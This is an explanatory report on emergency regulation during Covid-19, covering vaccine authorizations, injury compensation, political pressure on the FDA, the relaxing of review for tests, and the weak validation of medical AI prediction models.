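Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, used regulation 174 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which allows the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine in response to the spread of a disease. As in the United States, the vaccine was authorized with conditions but not licensed.

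Britain's regulator saved time through rolling review. Ordinarily, a company submits one large application after its trials finish. In a rolling review, it submits each batch of data as soon as it is ready, so officials may finish reviewing the animal studies and much of the manufacturing data before the Phase 3 results arrive. The FDA also saved some time by asking for detailed manufacturing data at least a month before an EUA application. But Britain's expert advisers met in private, while Pfizer's American application had to wait for a public meeting.

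The European Union also used rolling review, but on 21 December it granted Pfizer and BioNTech a conditional marketing authorization, which is a real licence based on incomplete data. The regulator must conclude that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, that the medicine meets an unmet need, and that making it available immediately is worth the risk of acting before all the data are in. The licence lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it and meet deadlines for the remaining studies.

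The EU took ten days longer than the United States and 19 days longer than Britain, but its authorization came with an expiry date and enforceable obligations to finish the research. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, since few doses were ready to ship and early vaccination was slow almost everywhere. If more doses had been ready, a 19-day delay at the height of a winter wave could have led to many deaths.

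### Who pays for injuries

A company that sells a new product to hundreds of millions of people faces a large risk of lawsuits, even if the product is good. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 removes most of that risk for emergency medical products. It lets the health secretary issue a declaration that protects those who make, distribute or administer the products from claims for losses connected with them. The only exception, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which requires more than ordinary negligence.

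Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs. They must file within one year of receiving the product and provide medical records to show that it directly caused a serious injury or death. GAO found that the programme received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 in response to the pandemic. By February 2023 it had not paid any Covid-19 claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023).

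The figures for all products since 2010, in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), had not improved much by June 2026:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,756 |
| Denied | 7,855 |
| Found eligible | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the claimants who received a decision were eligible. HRSA denied 5,754 claims, nearly three-quarters of all denials, because the claimant had missed the deadline or not sent the required records. Those denials do not show whether the product caused harm. Anyone can file a claim, so the thousands of claims filed are not a count of injuries.

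Most routine vaccines fall under a different scheme, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. It also limits lawsuits, but it gives people longer to file and presumes that the vaccine caused certain listed injuries. As of May 2026, the program still did not cover Covid-19 vaccines (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for the liability shield, because companies might otherwise have refused to supply a vaccine with two months of follow-up, or charged far more for it. But if the public accepts some of the risk of an early release, it seems fair to compensate the people who are harmed. The American programme has done that badly, and this could be corrected without changing the companies' immunity.

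### How an authorization ends

An EUA ends when the health secretary terminates the declaration behind it or when the FDA revokes it. The FDA can revoke it if the emergency is over, if the four findings no longer hold, or if "other circumstances" make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. Patients already taking an unapproved drug may continue if their doctor finds it necessary.

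Originally a declaration lapsed after one year unless the health secretary renewed it. In 2013 Congress replaced that limit with a requirement that, once an EUA has lasted more than a year, the secretary tell the manufacturer what is preventing full approval and what both sides should do about it. This is a weaker check, because an EUA now continues if nobody acts, as those for the bird flu tests from 2013 have.

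The emergency measures for Covid-19 rest on separate declarations and end at different times. The general public health emergency ended in May 2023, but this did not automatically affect the EUAs. In June 2026 the government announced that the EUA declarations for medical devices would end on 26 December 2026 and the one for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027 (Big Molecule Watch, *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, 2026). The liability protection will last longer, because HHS (2024) extended the PREP Act declaration to the end of 2029.

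The vaccines lost their EUAs earlier, on 27 August 2025, when the FDA revoked the three that remained, for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. In its notice, *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025), the FDA relied on the "other circumstances" clause. It pointed out that licensed vaccines now existed for some of the same people and that widespread immunity had reduced severe disease. It said that safety concerns were not the basis for its decision. Kennedy, announcing the change, said that the EUAs had once been used to justify broad mandates, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use*.

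On the same day, the FDA approved updated versions of the three vaccines, but only for people aged 65 and over and younger people with a high-risk condition. The revocation therefore also narrowed access. Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA pulls clearance of Pfizer, BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for children under 5* (2025) reported that Pfizer's vaccine was no longer available for children under five, because it had only ever had an EUA for that age group.

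## Political pressure on drug and vaccine decisions

The FDA's October 2020 standard for Covid-19 vaccines went well beyond what the law required, so the agency's leaders could have dropped it. The White House wanted them to, but they refused. Earlier that year, however, the FDA had twice authorized a treatment that President Trump was promoting, each time on thin evidence. The three cases are worth comparing because they involved the same statute, the same president and most of the same officials.

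Much of the inside information comes from a 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority. The panel obtained officials' emails and text messages and interviewed Stephen Hahn, who ran the FDA in 2020. Because the majority was investigating its political opponents, the messages and Hahn's testimony deserve more weight than the panel's commentary.

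### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, and a few small reports suggested that hydroxychloroquine might help. Hosts on Fox News promoted it. On 19 March Trump said that it "could be a game changer", and two days later he demanded on Twitter that it "be put in use IMMEDIATELY".

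The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine on 28 March. According to a later FDA memo, the evidence at the time consisted of laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a French report on 20 patients with a non-randomized comparison group. The authorization covered only hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for any purpose because it was an approved drug. For that drug, the authorization's main practical effect was to let the government distribute its own stockpile, but it also looked like an endorsement.

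The formal request had come from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds drugs and vaccines for emergencies. In April the Department of Health and Human Services removed BARDA's director, Rick Bright, and transferred him to the NIH. Bright said he had lost his job for opposing the drug, while Trump called him a disgruntled employee, according to CNN's *Ousted Federal Vaccine Chief Testifies In Whistleblower Hearing* (2020). Bright objected partly because some of the imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had tested samples, according to the Associated Press's *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

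Bright's own agency had asked for the authorization, which complicates his account. He said his superiors had ordered him to arrange much wider access, and that restricting the drug to hospitals was the compromise he managed to get. He had also quarrelled with them over contracts, so the drug may not have been the only reason for his removal.

The authorization lasted 79 days. On 24 April the FDA warned of heart rhythm problems, and on 15 June it revoked the authorization. By then a randomized trial in 150 hospital patients had found that the drug did not clear the virus any faster. A much larger trial, RECOVERY in Britain, had found that it did not reduce deaths, time in hospital or the need for a ventilator.

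The FDA's pharmacologists also found a mistake in the original reasoning, which was that patients' lungs seemed likely to reach the drug concentrations that had stopped the virus in the laboratory. The laboratory figures covered only free drug in the fluid around the cells, whereas the lung estimates included drug trapped inside cells. When only free drug was counted, the authorized doses were far too low, and doses high enough to work would have been toxic. The pharmacologists were re-examining studies that the agency had relied on in March, so a slower review might have caught the error before anyone received the drug under the EUA.

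Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, then pressed the FDA to authorize the drug again, this time for people outside hospital. Steven Hatfill, a doctor volunteering with him, drafted the request and had a Detroit hospital group submit it on 6 July, which kept the White House's role hidden. Hahn later told the panel that Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate. Hatfill denied that he and Navarro had wrongly pressured anyone, and Navarro said the panel was wrong to portray the drug as dangerous, according to Latin Post's *Donald Trump Tried Undermining FDA by Pushing Discredited COVID-19 Treatment* (2022). The FDA turned the request down in August.

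The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine in March but refused in August, although much the same people were pressing for it. The obvious difference is that the agency had randomized trials by August. The FDA might have authorized the drug in March even without Trump's involvement, because treatment guidelines in China and South Korea already included drugs of this kind, American doctors were prescribing them widely, and the law requires only that a product "may be effective".

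### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, contains antibodies that may help a patient who has not yet made any. The FDA wanted randomized trials but, according to Hahn, had trouble persuading university hospitals to run them. In April 2020 the agency set up a programme with the Mayo Clinic to give plasma to patients outside trials and record what happened to them.

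By late June the programme had safety data on more than 20,000 patients, and Hahn told a House of Representatives hearing that the early signs of effectiveness were "quite encouraging". But everyone in the programme received plasma, so the data could not show how patients would have done without it. The FDA could only compare patients whose plasma happened to be rich in antibodies with those whose plasma had few.

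The FDA was ready to issue an EUA in the second week of August. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, and other health officials objected that the evidence was too weak, and the FDA agreed to collect more. Trump was angry and reportedly told Collins that the authorization had to come by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened the following Monday. On Saturday he accused the FDA on Twitter of stalling until after the election. Hahn called him that afternoon to say that a decision was close or already made, and the FDA issued the EUA on Sunday.

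At a White House press conference the same day, Hahn said that of 100 people sick with Covid-19, plasma would have saved 35. The figure came from an analysis that Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, had sent him the night before. It showed a 35 per cent relative improvement in seven-day survival among patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and had received antibody-rich plasma within three days of diagnosis. The analysis compared them with patients who had received weaker plasma.

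Hahn had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. If 10 of every 100 patients on weak plasma die, cutting those deaths by 35 per cent leaves 6.5, so the stronger plasma saves three or four people in 100. It could save 35 only if all 100 would otherwise have died. Hahn corrected himself on Twitter the next day, without clearing the statement with the administration. Trump and Azar had made similar claims at the same event and never corrected them.

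The RECOVERY trial later tested convalescent plasma in more than 11,000 hospital patients. About 24 per cent died within 28 days whether or not they received it. The FDA narrowed the authorization in February 2021, and that December it limited plasma to patients with weakened immune systems.

The resistance in this case came mostly from the NIH. Several people at the FDA, including Marks, supported the EUA, and plasma was fairly safe. Trump's deadline probably changed the date of the EUA rather than the decision, and so made it less likely that anyone would check the commissioner's figures before he announced them.

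### The argument over two months

Hahn testified that during the summer the FDA had settled on two months of follow-up for vaccines and told the companies informally while they were planning their Phase 3 trials. In September the agency sent formal guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance.

The rule made a vaccine before the election on 3 November almost impossible. Moderna had begun its Phase 3 trial on 27 July, with two doses four weeks apart, so its first volunteers would not be two months past their second dose until late October. The FDA wanted half of the participants to have reached that point.

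On 23 September Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, told Hahn by telephone that the guidance was unnecessary, would delay a vaccine and would not get White House approval. Two officials described the call to Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues for *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (2020). That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move". Health Policy Watch reported him as saying that he had "tremendous trust" in the companies and saw no reason for further delay once they had good results.

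Another official gave Kaplan and colleagues a milder account, saying Meadows worried only that new rules mid-trial would confuse the manufacturers. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the FDA had already told the companies what it wanted, and the biotechnology industry's trade association publicly asked Azar to publish the guidance.

FDA staff then published a shortened version of the guidance themselves, in an appendix to the briefing papers for the 22 October meeting of the agency's outside vaccine advisers. They reordered the paragraphs and titled it as a summary of advice already given to companies. They posted the papers on 6 October, much earlier than usual. The White House had about an hour's warning. Later that day Meadows rang Hahn to say that the formal guidance was approved, and Trump complained on Twitter of "another political hit job".

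A month earlier, on 8 September, the heads of nine of the companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, had promised to seek authorization only after a Phase 3 trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective, according to Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020). The pledge was voluntary and set no minimum follow-up period, so a company with a good early result in October could have applied without breaking it. On 10 September, eight senior FDA officials warned in *USA Today* that political interference, real or perceived, could destroy the agency's credibility.

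Hahn had drawn a "bright line" between the FDA and Operation Warp Speed, but it was less sharp for Hahn himself. Citeline's *Hahn Pledges FDA Independence While Maintaining Role On Warp Speed* reports that he planned to join the programme's discussions but not its decisions. The line kept the people buying vaccines apart from the people judging them, but it did not protect the FDA from pressure from Meadows and Azar's staff, who worked above both groups.

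The White House confronted Hahn once more after the election. On the evening of 10 December, after the FDA's outside advisers voted for Pfizer's vaccine, Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorize it. The next morning Trump told Hahn on Twitter to get the vaccines out "NOW", and newspapers reported that Meadows had demanded Hahn's resignation if the FDA did not act that day. Hahn testified only that Meadows broke off in the middle of a remark that seemed to concern Hahn's job, then hung up when Hahn asked what he meant. The FDA issued the authorization that day. Because it had already decided to, the pressure probably saved no more than a few hours.

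### Russia and China

Russia's health ministry registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020 after early trials in 76 people, and President Vladimir Putin announced the registration. An association of clinical trial companies had asked the ministry to wait for Phase 3. The ministry also oversaw the institute that had developed the vaccine.

Sputnik V seems to have worked well. In February 2021 its developers reported 91.6 per cent efficacy, based on an interim analysis of about 20,000 volunteers. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers and could not get the underlying data, and neither the World Health Organization (WHO) nor the European Union's regulator cleared the vaccine. Hungary, which used several vaccines side by side in early 2021, provided better evidence. Researchers there estimated that Sputnik V prevented about 86 per cent of infections and 98 per cent of deaths.

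China started earlier, when its military approved a vaccine from CanSino for its own use on 25 June 2020. On 22 July the government began giving other vaccines to groups such as health workers and border staff. By November, state-owned Sinopharm said nearly a million people had received its vaccines. China had so little Covid-19 by then that the companies had to run their Phase 3 trials abroad.

The results were more mixed than Russia's:

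| Vaccine | First use outside trials | Efficacy against symptomatic disease in Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | August 2020 or soon after | About 92% |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | July 2020 | About 78% |
| Sinovac | July 2020 | About 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey |
| CanSino | June 2020 | About 58% |

The WHO eventually listed all three Chinese vaccines for emergency use. They protected better against severe illness than against infection. But during Hong Kong's 2022 outbreak, two doses of Sinovac's vaccine protected people over 60 noticeably less than two doses of Pfizer's. A third dose closed most of the gap.

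All four vaccines therefore reached the 50 per cent efficacy that the FDA asked for, though Sinovac barely did so in Brazil. There was still good reason to wait for Phase 3 results. In the economists' portfolio model, a typical candidate entering Phase 3 had less than a one-in-three chance of success, and a government that repeatedly approved vaccines at this stage would eventually give a useless or harmful one to a great many people. Early approval may also have somewhat reduced Russians' confidence in Sputnik V. In early 2021 about six in ten Russians told the pollster Levada that they did not want the vaccine, although distrust of the authorities in Russia is much older than Sputnik V.

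### Why the vaccine review held

Explanations for the outcome of the autumn dispute vary. After leaving office, Hahn credited FDA experts who took a united position, according to FDAnews' *Stephen Hahn Calls for Independent FDA to Protect Against Political Interference*. Mark McClellan, a former commissioner, thought that the established system of vaccine review was hard to disrupt, as the Duke Chronicle (2020) reported. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, told Kaplan and colleagues that industry scientists had also mattered, because few companies wanted to seem to be working to the president's timetable.

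The American cases line up as follows:

| | Hydroxychloroquine, March | Hydroxychloroquine, July–August | Plasma, August | Vaccine standard, September–October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA career staff | Views unclear | Opposed | Partly in favour | United in resisting |
| Standard written for the product | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meeting of outside advisers | No | No | No | Scheduled |
| Companies asking for strict review | No | No | No | Yes |
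| Randomized trials | None conclusive | No benefit | None conclusive | Still running |
| Result | Authorized | Refused | Authorized | Standard published |

The second column is the most informative. FDA staff turned down a White House campaign without a published standard, a panel of advisers or help from industry, so none of those three is necessary when good trials have already shown that a product does not work. In the vaccine dispute, nobody yet knew whether the products worked, and the FDA had all three as well as united staff. This one case cannot show which of them the agency needed.

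The informal advice given that summer may have mattered more than publication of the standard, because the companies already expected to collect two months of data when the White House objected. Publication came after the FDA had won the argument over publishing, so it cannot explain that win, but it probably made the standard harder to abandon.

The outside advisers' October meeting gave FDA staff a place to publish the guidance. Hahn had promised such meetings in August, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Drug Regulator Vows Outside Review of Any COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020) reported, and cancelling one would have caused a scandal. But nobody learned whether the panel could have stopped a bad decision, because it wanted the same outcome as the president when it voted in December.

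There is a fairly strong case that the companies had influence. They had to sell a new product to healthy people, and polls showed growing distrust of it. Some White House officials were claiming privately that industry disliked the guidelines, but executives at Johnson & Johnson and Merck undercut that claim by calling for the guidelines to be published. Hydroxychloroquine was a cheap generic and plasma came from donors, so no company stood to lose as much from a hasty authorization of either. Some vaccine companies were less cautious than others, however. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had repeatedly suggested that his trial might produce a result by the end of October.

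The Russian and Chinese cases do not clearly support this explanation. State bodies developed Sputnik V and the Sinopharm vaccines and had less to fear from buyers' doubts, but China also made early use of vaccines from Sinovac and CanSino, which were commercial companies. Both countries also differ from the United States in their courts, press and regulators, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of vaccine ownership.

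The American cases are also not independent of each other. Kaplan and colleagues describe the plasma mistake as a turning point for Hahn, after which he told senior scientists that he would take White House calls himself. He was also unlikely to lose his job so close to an election. Hahn might have handled the vaccine dispute differently if it had come first, in the spring.

Pfizer had planned to first analyse its trial results after 32 cases of Covid-19, which could have come in October. The company dropped that analysis after discussions with the FDA, and an executive later said that its laboratory had stopped testing stored samples until those discussions ended in early November. By the time Pfizer analysed the results, it had 94 cases. The delay was due partly to luck and partly to the FDA's preference for stronger evidence.

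Even so, the FDA never faced the hardest version of the problem, because there was no result to act on until after the election, when the follow-up was nearly complete. Suppose Pfizer had reported in mid-October that its vaccine appeared to be 90 per cent effective, with hundreds of Americans dying every day and the president demanding an authorization before the vote. Hahn would then have had to defend waiting another month. Good Morning America reported that Paul Offit, one of the FDA's outside advisers, had feared that the administration would take doses from Warp Speed and present them to the public as a gift.

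## Suspending review for whole classes of products: tests and medical algorithms

An EUA covers a single product, and the FDA must review that product's data before issuing one. In 2020 the agency also used a broader tool, enforcement discretion, in which a regulator announces that it will not enforce some requirement against a whole class of products. The requirement stays in the law, but the regulator won't enforce it against companies that meet certain conditions. A single announcement can allow hundreds of products onto the market, including some the regulator has never seen.

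The FDA had suspended review for whole classes of products for decades before Covid-19. Hospitals and commercial laboratories often develop tests for their own use. The FDA says it has the authority to regulate these tests but usually doesn't, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* explains.

### Too much review: the virus tests

That arrangement changed for Covid-19 tests on 4 February 2020, when Azar declared that the emergency justified EUAs for them. The FDA now expected a laboratory to get an EUA before using its own Covid-19 test, although the same laboratory could offer its own tests for most other diseases without asking the agency. The declaration was meant to speed up new products, but it added a requirement for some of the laboratories best placed to develop them.

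The FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day and expected it to meet the country's early needs. But one of the test's three components gave unreliable results in many of the public health laboratories that received it. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) found that many laboratories could not use the test for weeks, and the FDA had authorized no other during that time. The agency had little contact with those laboratories and was slow to realize how little testing they were doing. There was also no backup, according to FDA Law Blog's *All Too Few (Two Year Version)* (2022), because the FDA's policy had discouraged other laboratories from developing their own tests. Lawyers who represent companies the FDA regulates write the blog, but the inspector general's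 account is similar on the main points.

On 29 February the FDA relented and let certified laboratories start using their own tests once they had validated them, and apply for an EUA afterwards. It is unknown how many infections went undetected in the 25 days since the declaration, and shortages of swabs and chemicals would have limited testing anyway. But the virus was spreading in several American cities during those weeks, and officials could not see where.

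Home tests took far longer. Rinehart, in *Improving the FDA*, cites an estimate that 117,000 fewer people would have died if rapid home tests had been available from June to December 2020. The figure is hard to check because it depends on whether factories could have made enough tests and whether people would have stayed home after testing positive. But even a tenth of that number would be many deaths to accept for the sake of caution about a nasal swab.

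### Too little review: the antibody tests

On 16 March the FDA relaxed its rules again, this time for commercial manufacturers and for antibody tests. An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection in a person's blood and cannot show whether the person is infected now. A company could sell one without an EUA if it had checked the test's accuracy, notified the FDA, and ensured that reports of results carried a warning that the agency had not reviewed the test.

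The FDA had plausible reasons for the policy. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, senior FDA officials Shah and Shuren wrote that antibody tests could show how far the virus had spread and whether infection gave immunity. An error in an antibody test seemed less dangerous than a missed diagnosis. The FDA also meant to limit the tests to certified laboratories, whose staff could judge which ones were good.

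Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April the number had risen to 164, Fierce Biotech reported. Some manufacturers falsely claimed FDA approval, or sold their tests for diagnosis or home use. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, according to *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021). Local officials checked the tests and reported that they were about 20 per cent accurate.

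Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with antibodies whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the proportion of people without antibodies whom it correctly clears. In May the FDA recommended at least 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. Even a test that meets both can mislead when few people have had the disease, as this calculation for 10,000 people shows:

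| People already infected | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

In the spring of 2020, the true share in most of the United States was closer to the top of the table than the bottom. People who wrongly believed they had recovered and were therefore immune might have stopped taking precautions.

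The FDA soon had figures other than the companies' own, because the National Cancer Institute (NCI) began testing kits on a panel of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. Fierce Biotech reported that one kit, from the Chinese company Beroni, reached 90 per cent sensitivity when the NCI counted either of two kinds of antibody, but only 30 per cent for IgG, the longer-lasting kind. Of the first five kits whose results the government published, makers had withdrawn two and the FDA had removed Beroni's, CLP reported. These figures are rough because the panel was small. A score of 27 out of 30, or 90 per cent, is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 73 to 98 per cent. The FDA also warned that the samples were not a random selection and that results in ordinary use might differ.

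On 4 May the FDA restored most of the requirement, giving commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for an EUA and submit their data. RAPS reported that later that month the agency published a list of 28 tests it expected companies to stop distributing, including 11 that the makers had withdrawn themselves. By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and told border officials to watch for shipments from 88 firms.

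Review also missed some problems. The FDA authorized an antibody test from Chembio in April 2020 based on the company's data, then revoked the EUA in June after independent testing cast doubt on the test's accuracy. By November, though, reported sensitivities for tests with EUAs ranged from about 88 to 100 per cent and reported specificities from about 95 to 100 per cent, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*.

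Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its test office, later called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without authorization, even within the limits they had set (excerpted in Precision Vaccinations, *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*). They also partly blamed the Trump administration, which they said had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy and made insurers pay for them, including for uses that the science did not support (Oakes 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*).

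A similar relaxation caused less trouble with virus tests. Shuren and Stenzel noted that few commercial virus tests were sold under it, that the sellers had usually made the tests themselves, and that false claims were much rarer. Some antibody kits were sold by importers who had not made them. Exempting people who can check a product themselves and whose reputation depends on it seems fairly safe, and much safer than exempting anyone who submits a form.

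### Ending the exemption

Enforcement discretion is easier to start than to stop. In August 2020 HHS, the FDA's parent department, ordered the agency to stop requiring EUAs for tests that laboratories developed themselves, and reversed the order only in November 2021. GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022) reports that in September 2021 laboratories or companies could offer 370 tests whose applications the FDA had not yet reviewed, compared with 412 that it had authorized.

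By then authorized tests were plentiful, so the original reason for the policy had largely gone. FDA officials told GAO that as the number of unreviewed tests grew, the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits, but the agency didn't start phasing out the policy until November. It had not decided in advance what conditions would end the policy. GAO recommended that the FDA write down when it would start and stop such exemptions in a future emergency. HHS agreed, and the FDA published a draft policy in 2024.

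The exemption saved reviewers time at first but later left them with a queue of applications, which caused part of the delay. An EUA application from a commercial manufacturer was 100 or 200 pages long, at most a tenth the length of a full application, but the FDA had agreed to accept all of them. The inspector general found that many were poor and came from developers new to the agency.

### Algorithms in hospitals

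The FDA also relaxed its rules for medical software, which offers the most direct evidence on AI. An April 2020 policy on imaging let companies modify scanners and image-analysis software that the agency had already cleared, and offer them for Covid-19 patients without a new application, if the change created no undue risk. Another policy that month let companies sell apps for treating psychiatric conditions without the usual clearance, because many patients could no longer see a therapist in person.

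Some AI tools went through the case-by-case EUA process instead. In 2020 the FDA authorized CLEW Medical's software, which identifies intensive-care patients who are likely to deteriorate. In March 2021 it authorized an armband from Tiger Tech that uses light sensors and machine learning to look for signs of infection in people without symptoms. In a hospital study of 467 people, 69 of them infected, the armband flagged 98.6 per cent of the infected and cleared 94.5 per cent of the rest. The infected group was small, but the FDA had seen test results before hospitals and schools could buy the armband.

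Hospitals could also use prediction software that the FDA had never reviewed. In 2016 Congress had exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis for its advice themselves, but it was unclear to what extent the exemption covered risk scores. Dozens of American hospitals used the Deterioration Index, a score from the medical-records company Epic, to judge which Covid-19 patients were getting worse. Epic had built it from the records of patients treated before the pandemic.

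Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested the index on 392 Covid-19 patients and found a C index of 0.79. The C index is the chance that a score ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The result was respectable, but hospitals had started using the index before they knew it. Michigan also used another Epic tool, an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It turned the alarm off in April 2020 because the change in patients was setting it off too often. The alarm had worked on the earlier population but became unreliable when the population changed, even though nobody had altered the software.

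### What the reviewers found

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) repeatedly updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as new models appeared. Some used machine learning and others were simple scoring systems. Two researchers independently extracted the details of each model and used a standard checklist to judge its risk of bias, the risk that flaws in the study made the model look better than it was.

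By 7 April 2020 Wynants and colleagues had found 66 models, including 34 that diagnosed Covid-19 from medical images. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use. Some of the reported results were nearly perfect, which was a warning sign. One Chinese model for predicting severe disease in children had a perfect score, but its developers had built and tested it on the same 105 patients, only eight of whom were severely ill.

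The final version covered research up to February 2021 and found 731 models or tests of models. By then ordinary virus tests were widely available, so the reviewers concentrated on the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or become seriously ill:

| Risk of bias | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 545 | 90% |
| Unclear | 32 | 5% |
| Low | 29 | 5% |

The most common faults were too few patients (67 per cent) and poor or incomplete testing of the model's performance (56 per cent). In the sound studies that tested an existing model on new patients, the C index ranged from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.78.

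Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed machine learning for chest X-rays and CT scans in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2021. Their search found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, of which 415 remained after a first screening and 62 after checks on quality and documentation. They judged none of the models in those 62 papers to be of potential clinical use. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* summarizes their reasons as biased datasets, poor integration of data and insufficient validation. Some developers, for instance, had taken their healthy or ordinary-pneumonia images from a collection of young children's X-rays and their Covid-19 images from adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

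DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested for this kind of error in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They built models the way recent studies had and found that most of the models' performance came from shortcuts, such as markings on the image that differed between hospitals. They also found that testing a model on images from outside sources, the usual check, might miss the fault if the same shortcut appeared in those images too.

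These reviews show that most of the AI models that researchers rushed out in 2020 had been badly tested, but they don't show how many patients the models harmed. About two in five of the newly developed prediction models came in a form that doctors could use, such as a web calculator. Neither review counted how often doctors used them, and many models were probably never used in patient care. Outsiders could find faults in published models more easily than in commercial ones like Epic's, whose inner workings were secret.

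### How the FDA regulates such software now

The FDA tied the end of its 2020 software policies to the end of the public health emergency in May 2023 and gave companies another 180 days to apply for ordinary clearance. This was more orderly than the end of the testing exemption, but one company still released a new product during those 180 days. In June 2023, Akili used the policy on psychiatric software to release a video game for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which the FDA cleared a year later.

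Most makers of AI devices now enter the American market by showing the FDA that their product is "substantially equivalent" to something already on sale. A company can also ask the FDA to approve planned software changes in advance, so that it does not have to return for each one. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that brought more hospital risk scores under its authority, and in January 2026 it loosened that guidance.

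The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes a broader shift at the FDA from review before sale towards monitoring afterwards. It reports law professor Catherine Sharkey's argument that lawsuits can help by revealing information about unforeseen risks. That may work in normal times, but lawsuits would help much less in an emergency, because the PREP Act's liability shield also covers the makers of authorized AI devices.

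### The NHS data contracts

Britain is a test case for whether emergency arrangements last. In March 2020 NHS England, which runs England's health service, brought in several technology companies to build a data store for managing the pandemic. One was Palantir, an American data company known for its work with intelligence agencies, which charged £1 for the first three months. Another was Faculty, a London AI company that helped forecast hospital admissions. The government published the contracts in June, after the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove had threatened to sue.

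In December 2020 Palantir received a two-year contract worth about £23 million, again without an open competition. openDemocracy went to court, and the government agreed to consult the public before extending the company's work beyond Covid-19. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to run a data platform for the whole health service in England.

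Ministers had used special notices to make health bodies share confidential patient information for Covid-19 purposes. Those notices, which gave the data store its legal permission, expired in June 2022, but Palantir remained the supplier. NHS England held a competition for the 2023 contract, so Palantir may have won on merit, but by then it had spent more than three years learning the health service's data while the health service's staff learned its software. An expiry date on a permission does not remove that kind of advantage. The case offers little evidence about safety, however, because NHS England cut short only competition and publicity.

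### Ethics with urgency

In June 2020 Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, argued that a crisis calls for faster ethical review of AI, and does not excuse going without it. The Cambridge research centre where some of them worked summarized their minimum requirements in CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020):

- a quick exercise to foresee what might go wrong;
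- checks that the system behaves as intended;
- continuing oversight by people independent of its makers.

They suggested that this approach need not cause delays and could bring benefits sooner, because the public would trust the technology more. Jess Whittlestone told Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, that it meant anticipating problems and building safety into AI systems. Stephen Cave, who led another Cambridge centre, separately warned that relaxed standards could do harm long after the pandemic, according to the University of Cambridge.

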